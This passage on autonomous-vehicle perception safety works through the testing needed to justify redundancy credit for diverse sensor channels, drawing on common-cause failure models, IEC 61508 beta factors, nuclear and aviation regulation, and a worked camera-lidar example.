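1. Human drivers cause one death in about 250 million km. One labelled frame for every 10 m gives 25 billion frames.
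2. Statistical confidence of 95% requires about three times as many, or 75 billion.
3. Making the car ten times safer than a human driver raises this to 750 billion.
4. Only half of the acceptable risk is available for perception errors, which doubles the total to 1.5 trillion.

At their lowest labelling cost, €0.775 per frame, this would cost about €1.16 trillion, or a third of Germany's economic output that year.

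Two independent channels would greatly reduce the testing needed to show that a system meets a target of one fatal perception failure in five billion kilometres. In this best case, each channel could fail as often as once in about 71,000 km, the square root of that distance. With a correlation of 0.01 between channel failures, the joint failure probability is roughly 0.01 times that of a single channel, so each channel could fail no more than once in 50 million km.

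| How the developer tests | Labelled frames | Labelling cost |
|---|---|---|
| The whole system directly | 1.5 trillion | €1.16 trillion |
| Two channels, assumed independent | 52 million | about €40 million |
| Two channels, correlation of 0.01 | 37 billion | about €29 billion |

The figures for two channels include a separate test set for each channel and reflect a slightly stricter confidence level. A third channel would lower the last figure to about five billion frames if the correlations were similarly small. Gottschalk and colleagues doubt that even this is practical, and note that the networks they tested had far higher correlations.

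Berk and colleagues reached a similar result for a majority vote among three identical sensors. They used a beta-binomial distribution for correlations of 0.01 and above. In this distribution, each measurement cycle has its own random difficulty, much as each input does in the Eckhardt–Lee model, and the correlation determines how widely the difficulty varies. They used another model for smaller correlations, where the beta-binomial calculation is numerically unstable.

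They then asked how long an error-free test drive would have to last to show, with 95% probability, that the whole system makes at most one dangerous error in ten million hours. The values below for correlations of 0.01 and 0.1 are calculated from their model.

| Correlation between sensors | Error-free test drive |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 hours |
| 0.0001 | 5,900 hours |
| 0.01 | about 570,000 hours |
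| 0.1 | about 5 million hours |
| 1 | 19.2 million hours |

The 40-hour result depends heavily on the length of a demand. Berk and colleagues treat each cycle of a twentieth of a second as a separate demand, so independent errors rarely fall in the same one. If a demand lasted an hour, the same calculation would give about 10,500 hours. Gottschalk and colleagues' figure of 52 million frames has the same weakness. It comes from multiplying failure probabilities per kilometre, and multiplying them per frame would reduce it to about five million. A developer who assumes independence can therefore make the test look shorter by dividing the same drive into smaller pieces.

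A 40-hour test would also contain very little bad weather. In Berk and colleagues' example region, it rains 15% of the time and snows 5% of the time. A test with those proportions would include six hours of rain and two hours of snow, so it could hardly reveal that two sensors fail together in snow.

### Proving that the correlation is low enough

A developer who wants to use the shorter test first has to prove that the correlation is low. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how much data this would take. Let T be the acceptable probability that both channels fail on one demand. Under independence, each channel may then fail with probability √T. The calculation has three steps:

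1. Dependence adds about ρ√T to the joint failure probability. To keep this no larger than T, the correlation ρ must be at most √T.
2. Even if the true correlation is zero, the value measured over N demands varies by chance, typically by about 1/√N. The test can rule out correlations above √T only if z/√N ≤ √T, where z depends on the required confidence.
3. Solving for N gives N ≥ z²/T. For 95% confidence in a one-sided test, z is 1.645, so N must be at least 2.7/T.

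Testing the whole system directly takes about 3/T demands. Proving that the correlation is low enough therefore takes almost as much data as the direct test it was meant to replace. The formula for chance variation is not very accurate for rare failures, but a simple count leads to the same conclusion.

Suppose a developer has recorded n failures of channel A, and channel B worked correctly every time. If B fails with probability q when A fails, the chance of this result is (1 − q)ⁿ, or about e^(−nq). That chance falls to 5% when nq is about 3, so the developer can be 95% confident that q is below about 3/n.

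The table applies this bound to a channel A that fails once in 10,000 demands.

| Failures of A, with none of B | Upper bound on B's conditional failure probability | Demands needed to record them | Both fail at most once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 300,000 | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 3 million | 1 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 30 million | 10 million |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 300 million | 100 million |

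The developer needs 300 million demands to support the multiplied figure of one joint failure in 100 million, and a direct test of the pair would need the same number. The two numbers match in every row. If A fails on a fraction p of N demands, the developer records n = pN failures, and the bound on the joint failure probability is p × 3/(pN), or 3/N. A's failure rate cancels out, so recording A's failures separately does not reduce the number of demands needed.

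The developer also has to find A's failures without using B. A search of fleet recordings for objects that B detected and A did not needs no human labels, but it cannot find objects that both channels missed, so B will have detected every object on the resulting list.

*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) had made the general argument decades earlier, about voting among separately written programs. Butler and Finelli worked at NASA, where the safety targets for flight software were about as strict as Mobileye's 2017 target. A majority vote among three programs fails when any two of them fail together, so the system's failure probability is at least as high as the probability that any given pair fails together. If the system must fail less than once in a billion hours, each pair must also fail together less often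 than that. Proving this for a pair without assuming independence takes as much testing as proving it for the whole system.

In their example, each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the programs failed independently, joint failures would occur on the order of once in ten billion hours, but suppose the true rate is once in ten million. A test lasting 100 years would have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and the developer might conclude that the programs were independent. But each program would fail only about nine times during the test, and by the same reasoning as above, nine failures without a joint failure would only show that the conditional failure probability was below about 30%.

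Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can never establish independence at such low failure rates, though they can disprove it. Programs that fail often enough to study may behave differently from programs that almost never fail. A mathematical model of dependence would not solve the problem either, because researchers could check it only at the higher failure rates. Butler and Finelli are more willing to assume independence for physical faults in electronic parts with separate power supplies, housings and shielding, but a camera and a lidar separated in these ways can still be exposed to the same fog.

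### How weak dependence can still save testing

Testing channels separately can reduce the total testing needed even if their failures are slightly correlated. At a correlation of 0.01, the 37 billion frames that Gottschalk and colleagues calculated are still 40 times fewer than 1.5 trillion. At a correlation of 0.0001, the test drive that Berk and colleagues calculated is more than 3,000 times shorter than for a single sensor. A developer who could justify a low upper limit on the correlation would therefore need much less testing, even without proving independence. Berk and colleagues make this point, but they expect that proving a low correlation would probably take even more testing. The developer saves testing only if the limit comes from a method that needs less of it than counting joint failures in ordinary driving.

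Physics can supply part of the evidence. Radar waves pass through fog that scatters laser light, so there is good reason to expect fog to add few joint misses between radar and lidar. But this argument covers one cause at a time and gives no joint miss rate for objects that are hard for both sensors to detect.

Testing in difficult conditions can supply more evidence. Suppose 1% of pedestrian encounters happen in dense fog. If a developer records 3,000 encounters in fog and the two channels never miss the same pedestrian, their joint miss rate in fog is below about one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. Fog then contributes at most one joint miss per 100,000 encounters overall. Reaching the same bound in ordinary driving would take 300,000 encounters, because only 1% of them would be in fog. The test must use fog and pedestrians like those on real roads, and it cannot rule out joint misses from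 causes that the developer did not think to test.

A developer could also measure joint failures once in a very large set of recordings and rely on that result for many software updates, testing only the separate channels after each one. This assumes that an update does not make the channels more dependent, which is doubtful if the developer retrains both networks on the same new examples or labels. If the raw recordings still exist, running both updated channels on them would be safer.

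A less ambitious target reduces the need for the product rule. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua now require an average time between failures at least as long as for human drivers. Weast puts the human rate of injury accidents at one per 50,000 hours. Showing with 95% confidence that joint sensing failures are no more frequent than this would take about 150,000 hours of driving without a joint failure. A fleet of 100 cars could cover that in 1,500 hours per car, and the developer could count joint failures without assuming independence.

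## How much credit a diversity claim can carry

A developer who cannot show that two channels fail independently may still claim that the second one helps. The second channel's **credit** is the factor by which it lowers the rate of missed hazards. If channel B fails on a fraction q of the demands on which channel A fails, the pair fails q times as often as A alone, so the credit is 1/q.

The table starts from a channel A that misses one hazard in 10,000, in a car that brakes if either channel reports one.

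| Conditional failure probability of B | Credit | Both fail once in |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 20,000 demands |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 million |
| 0.0001 (independent, B as reliable as A) | 10,000 | 100 million |

If B failed independently, the credit would be one divided by B's own failure rate. Comparing this with the measured credit shows how much is lost to shared failures. The measured credits below are calculated from the earlier counts.

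| First channel, then second | Credit if independent | Measured credit |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, then lidar (nuScenes, all distances) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Camera, then lidar (nuScenes, under 10 m) | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| ResNet-50, then ALIGN | about 4 | 1.9 |
| Two letter networks that shared nothing | 9.6 | 1.6 |
| Two digit networks | about 200 | 1.8 |

The digit networks are an unfavourable case because they differed only in numerical precision. Still, the credit was below 4 for all of these second channels, and it was not reliably higher for the more accurate ones.

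Separately written programs have done better. Bishop reports that, on average, a majority vote of three programs failed about 4 times less often than a single program in the NASA experiment, and about 13 times less often in the later flight-control experiment. But individual triples varied widely. In the NASA experiment, between 60% and 80% of them masked every failure, while about a tenth cut failures by a fifth or less. A developer has one particular set of channels, so they cannot claim the average improvement for it.

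### The beta factor

Engineers of industrial safety systems often set the credit with a single number, the **beta factor** (β), the fraction of a channel's failures assumed to affect the redundant channels too. If each channel fails at rate λ, the model splits that rate into an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a shared part, βλ. When failures are rare, nearly all joint failures come from the shared part, so the credit is close to 1/β.

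The best-known way to choose β is a questionnaire in part 6 of IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems. A draft of that part (IEC 1997) sets out the questionnaire. An engineer answers questions about cabling, design, maintenance, training and testing, adds up the points, and looks up the corresponding β. Sensors and logic (the electronics that process their signals) have separate scales.

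| Score | β for logic | β for sensors | Credit for sensors, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 5% | 10% | 10 |
| 45 to 70 | 2% | 5% | 20 |
| 70 to 120 | 1% | 2% | 50 |
| 120 or more | 0.5% | 1% | 100 |

exida's *The importance of considering common cause with redundant systems* gives the same overall ranges for the published standard. The draft warns that anything below the lowest values would be hard to justify. Even the best pair of sensors therefore earns a credit of 100, far short of the 10,000 that independence would give in the first table.

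Sensing by different physical principles, such as pressure and temperature, scores only 7.5 points, while testing the equipment against heat, vibration, humidity and electrical interference scores 20. Frequent self-tests can triple the 7.5 points, because many shared hardware failures do not affect all channels at once, so a test may catch the first failure before the second occurs. In the draft's worked example for logic, diversity lowers the β for detectable failures from 5% to 2% when self-testing is poor and from 1% to 0.5% when it is good. Diversity therefore lowers β by a factor of about two in this example, and good self-testing lowers it by a factor of four or five.

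IEC had no data on common-cause hardware failures to calibrate these tables, so it relied on engineering judgement. Later field data suggest that this judgement was optimistic, at least for one industry. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They proposed β values of 11% to 20%, where an industry handbook had used 5% to 7%. For gas detectors, β rose from 7% to 15%, which cuts the maximum credit from about 14 to about 7. Results varied greatly between installations, and some had no common-cause failures in certain equipment groups. The study covered groups of similar components, so a camera and a lidar, which are less alike, might share fewer hardware faults.

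The larger difficulty is that β describes hardware failures rather than perception errors. The method estimates the rate of common-cause failures by multiplying the rate of random hardware failures by a fraction. IEC concedes that the justification for linking the two rates is tenuous, but suggests why the link appears in practice. For example, frequent breakdowns lead to more repairs, and each repair gives a technician another chance to make the same mistake on every channel. Nothing similar connects a network's missed pedestrians to the rate at which its processor breaks down. IEC considered it impracticable to model software failures in this way and warned users not to treat the result as an overall failure rate that includes them. The 2010 edition still covers only hardware-related common-cause failures, according to Interoperable Europe's *IEC 61508-6:2010*.

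A carmaker can reasonably use a beta factor of 1% for power supplies, connectors and processors. Applying the same figure to pedestrians missed in fog would mean using answers to questions about cable routing and maintenance to estimate how much fog affects two sensors at once.

### Caps on nuclear protection systems

Nuclear regulators limit credit more bluntly, by capping the reliability an operator may claim. A reactor protection system must shut the reactor down when something goes wrong, so engineers measure its reliability as a probability of failure per demand, as they do for a channel that must detect a pedestrian.

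*Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), from the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), gives one failure in 10,000 demands as the best reliability that can be justified for a single computer-based safety system with current techniques. Supporting that figure by random testing at 99% confidence takes about 46,000 tests without a failure.

Despite significant research, ONR still considers it an open question whether an operator may multiply the failure probabilities of two complex computer-based systems. Where a plant needs a failure probability below one in 10,000 and a failure could release large amounts of radioactive material, ONR expects the second system to be simple hardware. It may accept two diverse computer-based systems as an exception, but only after a case-by-case justification that includes an independent assessment of everything that could make both fail.

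Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, needed protection that would fail no more than once in ten million demands. Its designers typically assigned one failure in 1,000 demands to a computer-based primary system and one in 10,000 to a secondary system, then multiplied the two. The secondary system therefore reduced the claimed probability of failure by a factor of 10,000, the full credit it would get if the two systems failed independently, but the justification relied on the secondary system being simple and built from hardware.

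ONR also tells inspectors to be wary of operators who claim many small credits. Several low-integrity computer-based systems that could each interrupt the same accident should together be credited with reducing risk by a factor of no more than about ten. The warning also applies to a car with several driver-assistance functions, each of which might be credited with catching some hazards the others miss.

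Regulators and technical organizations from nine countries take a similar position in *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), by the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software. They consider total independence extremely hard, and usually impossible, to demonstrate. They advise caution about any claim that a computer-based system has a failure probability below one in 10,000, and say their positions also apply to machine learning in nuclear plants.

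Two of their requirements contrast with integrity decomposition, which lets a carmaker build each of two channels to a lower grade. An operator cannot use diversity to make up for missing evidence that each channel meets its own specification, and diverse systems that share a function must normally all belong to the same safety class. The operator can therefore use diversity only to strengthen systems that are already well built.

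Adding a third channel does not remove the limit. A draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* explains that common-cause failure limits overall reliability, however many redundant parts there are.

These caps are judgements about what anyone can prove, and a particular pair of systems may be far better than its cap. They also come from an industry where demands are rare and the correct response is usually to shut down, so the reasoning behind them is more likely to hold for cars than the numbers are.

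### Dissimilar software in aircraft

Aviation regulators set a stricter target, requiring that a failure condition that could destroy an aircraft occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain this number. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about ten million hours. If ten systems each have ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and none should occur in the life of the fleet, the allowed rate for each condition is one failure in a billion hours.

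No amount of testing can confirm such a rate for software, so developers follow guidelines such as DO-178B, which require more rigorous development and checking as the consequences of failure grow. Experts from certification authorities in the Americas and Europe doubted that this is enough for a complex single channel. They recommended adding fault tolerance, such as diverse and redundant implementations or a simple design. The recommendation, as Littlewood and Rushby quote it, includes no credit factor for diversity.

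Littlewood and Rushby report that the parts of Airbus flight-control systems that use diverse software have apparently had no critical failures over a very large number of flights. They add that such a record takes years of operation to build and, even then, is hard to turn into a reliability figure.

The record also covers only the parts that are diverse. In October 2008, an Airbus A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, because software with no diverse backup used a poor algorithm for rejecting brief spikes in angle-of-attack data. Fusion software can be the same kind of weak point in a car with separate camera and lidar networks.

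### What the car standards ask for

According to Julitz and colleagues, ISO 26262's analysis of dependent failures has to cover communication, interfaces and systematic coupling, as well as the shared inputs and other sources of dependence described earlier. Two networks trained on the same faulty labels would fit best under systematic coupling, because one development mistake puts the same weakness into both. Developers can use the list to identify causes to look for, but it includes no credit factor for ruling them out.

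Weather falls under ISO 21448, and Possenti and colleagues class it as a triggering condition, a circumstance that turns a system limitation into dangerous behaviour. Hardware, calibration and software faults fall under ISO 26262.

Dividing the analysis between two standards makes sense for single causes but can miss combinations. A misaligned sensor is a fault under one standard and fog is a triggering condition under the other, yet fog can make the misalignment harder to detect. A developer who keeps the two analyses separate could find each risk acceptable and never assess them together. A diversity claim therefore needs a single list of shared causes that covers both standards and includes the training data and labels.

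### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that two channels fail independently, provided one channel is so simple that it may contain no dangerous faults. They call such a channel "possibly perfect" because it might never fail critically, however long it operates.

Channel A is an ordinary complex channel that fails on a demand with probability p_A. Channel B is the simple one, and p_B is the probability that it is imperfect. Either channel can make the system safe. The argument then runs as follows:

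1. The system fails only if A fails and B fails too.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect.
3. Assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
4. The system then fails with probability at most P(A fails and B is imperfect).
5. Whether B is imperfect is a fact about B as a whole and does not change from one demand to the next. Learning that A has failed on this demand therefore does not make B's imperfection more likely, and the probability in step 4 equals p_A × p_B.

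The usual method of multiplying two channels' failure probabilities is unsound because hard demands raise both probabilities at once. That problem doesn't arise here because p_B is the probability that B is imperfect, not the rate at which B fails. In step 3, we already assume that an imperfect B would fail on every hard demand.

This result holds if the two probabilities are known, but in practice an assessor has to estimate them, and doubts about one can spread to the other. If A fails in a test because its developers misunderstood a requirement, B's developers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability C that some shared cause defeats both channels, and assume that the system then always fails. With P_A and P_B as the assessor's estimates, the bound becomes approximately

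P(system fails) ≤ C + P_A × P_B.

In the example, C is one in 100,000, P_A is one in 1,000 and P_B is one in 100. The product of P_A and P_B is also one in 100,000, so adding C gives a total of two in 100,000. The credit for channel B is therefore 50, rather than the 100 that the product alone would give.

The value of C comes from practice. UK assessors commonly accept no figure below about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000 for any system, and British nuclear guidance recommends one in 100,000 as a limit for common-cause faults. C soon outweighs the product of P_A and P_B. If both were one in 10,000, their product would be one in 100 million, but the failure probability claimed for the system could still be no lower than about one in 100,000. The credit for diversity would be 10, and no improvement to B could raise it.

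Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that this may be too cautious for systems that need extreme reliability, because C covers both real shared faults and mere dependence between an assessor's beliefs. They describe an alternative by Littlewood and Povyakalo that multiplies the claims and adds the doubts. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that A fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and 90% confident that B's probability of imperfection is below one in 10,000. The doubts add up to 15%, so the assessor can be 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extended the argument to "quasi-perfect" channels in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

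A learned perception channel seldom qualifies as possibly perfect. A single failure in final testing rules out the claim, and Littlewood and Rushby would then replace the whole channel. Every published pedestrian detector misses some pedestrians, so its probability of imperfection is 1, the bound reduces to p_A, and the credit is 1. Nor can a network be proved correct, because nobody has a complete definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels or laser points to prove it against. The claim also covers the entire channel, including its sensor, so a lidar channel with faultless software would still be imperfect in dense fog.

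Simple monitors are better candidates. Littlewood and Rushby suggest letting a small, formally verified program watch a complex system and raise an alarm if the system violates a safety property. In a car, such a program might compare the stopping distance at the current speed with the distance at which the sensors can detect a pedestrian. A developer could plausibly prove that comparison correct, but it would still rely on a measured detection distance. The monitor also introduces false alarms, so a developer has to bound the probability that it brakes unnecessarily.

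### What can earn more credit

Whenever possible, the nuclear regulators require functional diversity, in which each system measures something different. For the image-recognition networks, the credit rose from 1.2 for a second ResNet-50 to 1.9 for ALIGN because ALIGN was trained with a different method and on different images and labels.

Differences between sensors can give much more protection against a particular cause of failure. Radar should deserve almost as much credit in fog as in clear air, but it may deserve little in either for detecting a person beside a parked van. A list of prescribed differences is therefore a reason to expect some credit, but it isn't enough to determine how much.

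Testing B on A's recorded failures measures the credit directly. If B detected all 300 pedestrians that A missed, the 3/n bound on B's miss rate in these cases is 1%, which supports a credit of 100. If B missed three of the 300, the bound rises to about 2.6% and the credit falls to 39.

Even if the developer finds A's failures without using B, the record of those failures loses its value as evidence of diversity once either network is trained on it. B may then do well on A's old failures because it has learned those scenes, while both networks still fail on new ones. Developers will want to train on their failures, so they need to set some aside that neither network is ever trained on.

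Butler and Finelli's argument about rare failures implies that a credit measured on an early version of A, which failed once in 100 demands, is also weak evidence about a later version that fails once in 10,000.

**A separate claim for each weather condition.** Let w be the share of A's failures that occur in a given condition, and q the probability that B also fails when A fails in that condition. The overall probability that B fails when A fails is the sum of w × q over all conditions. This is a weighted average, so it cannot exceed the largest q. The credit in the worst condition is therefore safe for any mix of weather, even if a car moves from a dry city to a foggy coast.

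The guarantee holds only if the conditions cover every demand and q stays the same within each one. Broad categories undermine it, since a single category for spray would hide how much worse the camera does at night behind brake lights. But narrow categories contain few recorded failures, so they produce wide bounds. The worst-case rule can also leave a developer with almost nothing to claim, and then the only option left is not to drive in that condition.

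**Leaving the operational design domain.** If a car stops safely when it meets dense fog, the safety claim no longer depends on its sensors working in fog. It depends instead on the detector that recognizes the fog. The relevant measure is the share of joint misses in which the detector had already flagged the fog, which may be much lower than the share of all fog it recognizes. A detector could recognize 95% of fog and still fail in the patches where the camera and the lidar both miss a pedestrian.

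A camera network that classifies the weather is a poor choice of monitor if it learned from the same images as the camera's pedestrian detector, because both may lack examples of fog at night. Lee's method, which estimates the lidar's range from fog echoes, is more promising because denser fog produces more echoes while weakening the pedestrian's. It shares the lidar's hardware, though, so a frozen data stream could disable the lidar and its monitor together. A roadside visibility sensor shares nothing with the car but may be several kilometres from the fog bank.

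The detector must also be able to trigger a response on its own. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. As Littlewood and Rushby describe the incident, two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one judged healthier sent the commands. Both had known faults, and the one in charge could not transmit. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer discarded its alarm unless both control computers had failed. A car would have an equivalent flaw if it discarded the fog alarm as long as the camera and the lidar reported being healthy.

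This measure also works only if the car has time to respond. A car can slow down as fog thickens, but it cannot stop before sudden spray blocks its camera, so the diversity claim still has to account for spray.

### A worked claim

Suppose a car brakes if either its camera channel or its lidar channel reports a pedestrian, and its developer wants to claim credit for the lidar channel as a backup. The claim covers only missed pedestrians. All the inputs to this example are assumed.

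| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Labelled pedestrian demands from ordinary driving | 10 million |
| Share of those demands in dense fog | 1% |
| Camera misses | 400 in clear weather, 200 in rain, 400 in fog |
| Lidar misses among those camera misses | 4 in clear weather, 10 in rain, 200 in fog |
| Fog demands that the fog detector flags | 95% |
| Camera misses in fog that it flags | 380 of 400 |
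| Joint misses in fog that it flags | 190 of 200 |
| Car's response to a flag | Always stops safely in time |
| Reserve for shared causes that the recordings cannot reveal | 1 in 100,000 demands |

The camera misses 1,000 pedestrians in 10 million, or one in 10,000. If the lidar missed pedestrians at the same rate, independently of the camera, the developer could claim that both sensors would miss the same pedestrian one time in 100 million.

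The recordings support much less credit. Two conditions have few joint misses, so the developer uses 95% upper confidence bounds on the counts, calculated from the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. The credit each condition supports is the number of camera misses divided by the bound.

| Condition | Camera misses | Joint misses | Upper bound on joint misses | Credit |
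|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 400 | 4 | 9.2 | 44 |
| Rain | 200 | 10 | 17 | 12 |
| Fog | 400 | 200 | 225 | 1.8 |

A claim that must hold for any mix of weather has to use the worst credit, 1.8, which gives one joint miss in about 18,000 demands. For the recorded mix, the 214 joint misses have an upper bound of about 240, which supports a claim of one joint miss in 42,000 demands and a credit of 4.2.

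The developer then excludes fog. The detector removes 95,000 of the 100,000 fog demands, leaving 9.905 million demands. The camera misses 620 of the remaining pedestrians, and both channels miss 24 (4 in clear weather, 10 in rain and 10 in unrecognized fog). The upper bound for 24 joint misses is about 34, or one in 290,000 demands, which raises the credit to 18.

Finally, the developer adds the reserve, which plays the part of C in Littlewood and Rushby's formula. It stands for shared causes that would not appear in the recordings, such as a pedestrian whom neither sensor picked up and nobody labelled, or a bent bracket that shifts both sensors next year. The total is

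0.0000034 + 0.00001 = 0.0000134,

or one joint miss in about 75,000 demands. The camera alone would miss one pedestrian in 16,000 under the same conditions, so the lidar's final credit is 4.7. The claim is more than a thousand times weaker than the one based on independence.

The two assumptions that most need checking are the share of joint misses in fog that the detector flags and the size of the reserve. If the detector had flagged only 100 of the 200 joint misses in fog, while still recognizing 95% of fog demands, the claim would weaken to one in 43,000. The reserve matters even more, and its value here comes from British nuclear practice, not from measurements on cars. Lowering it to one in a million would strengthen the claim to about one in 230,000 and raise the credit to 14. To justify the lower value, the developer would need to look for pedestrians that both channels missed and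 no annotator marked, for example by comparing the car's recordings with footage from roadside cameras at the same crossings.
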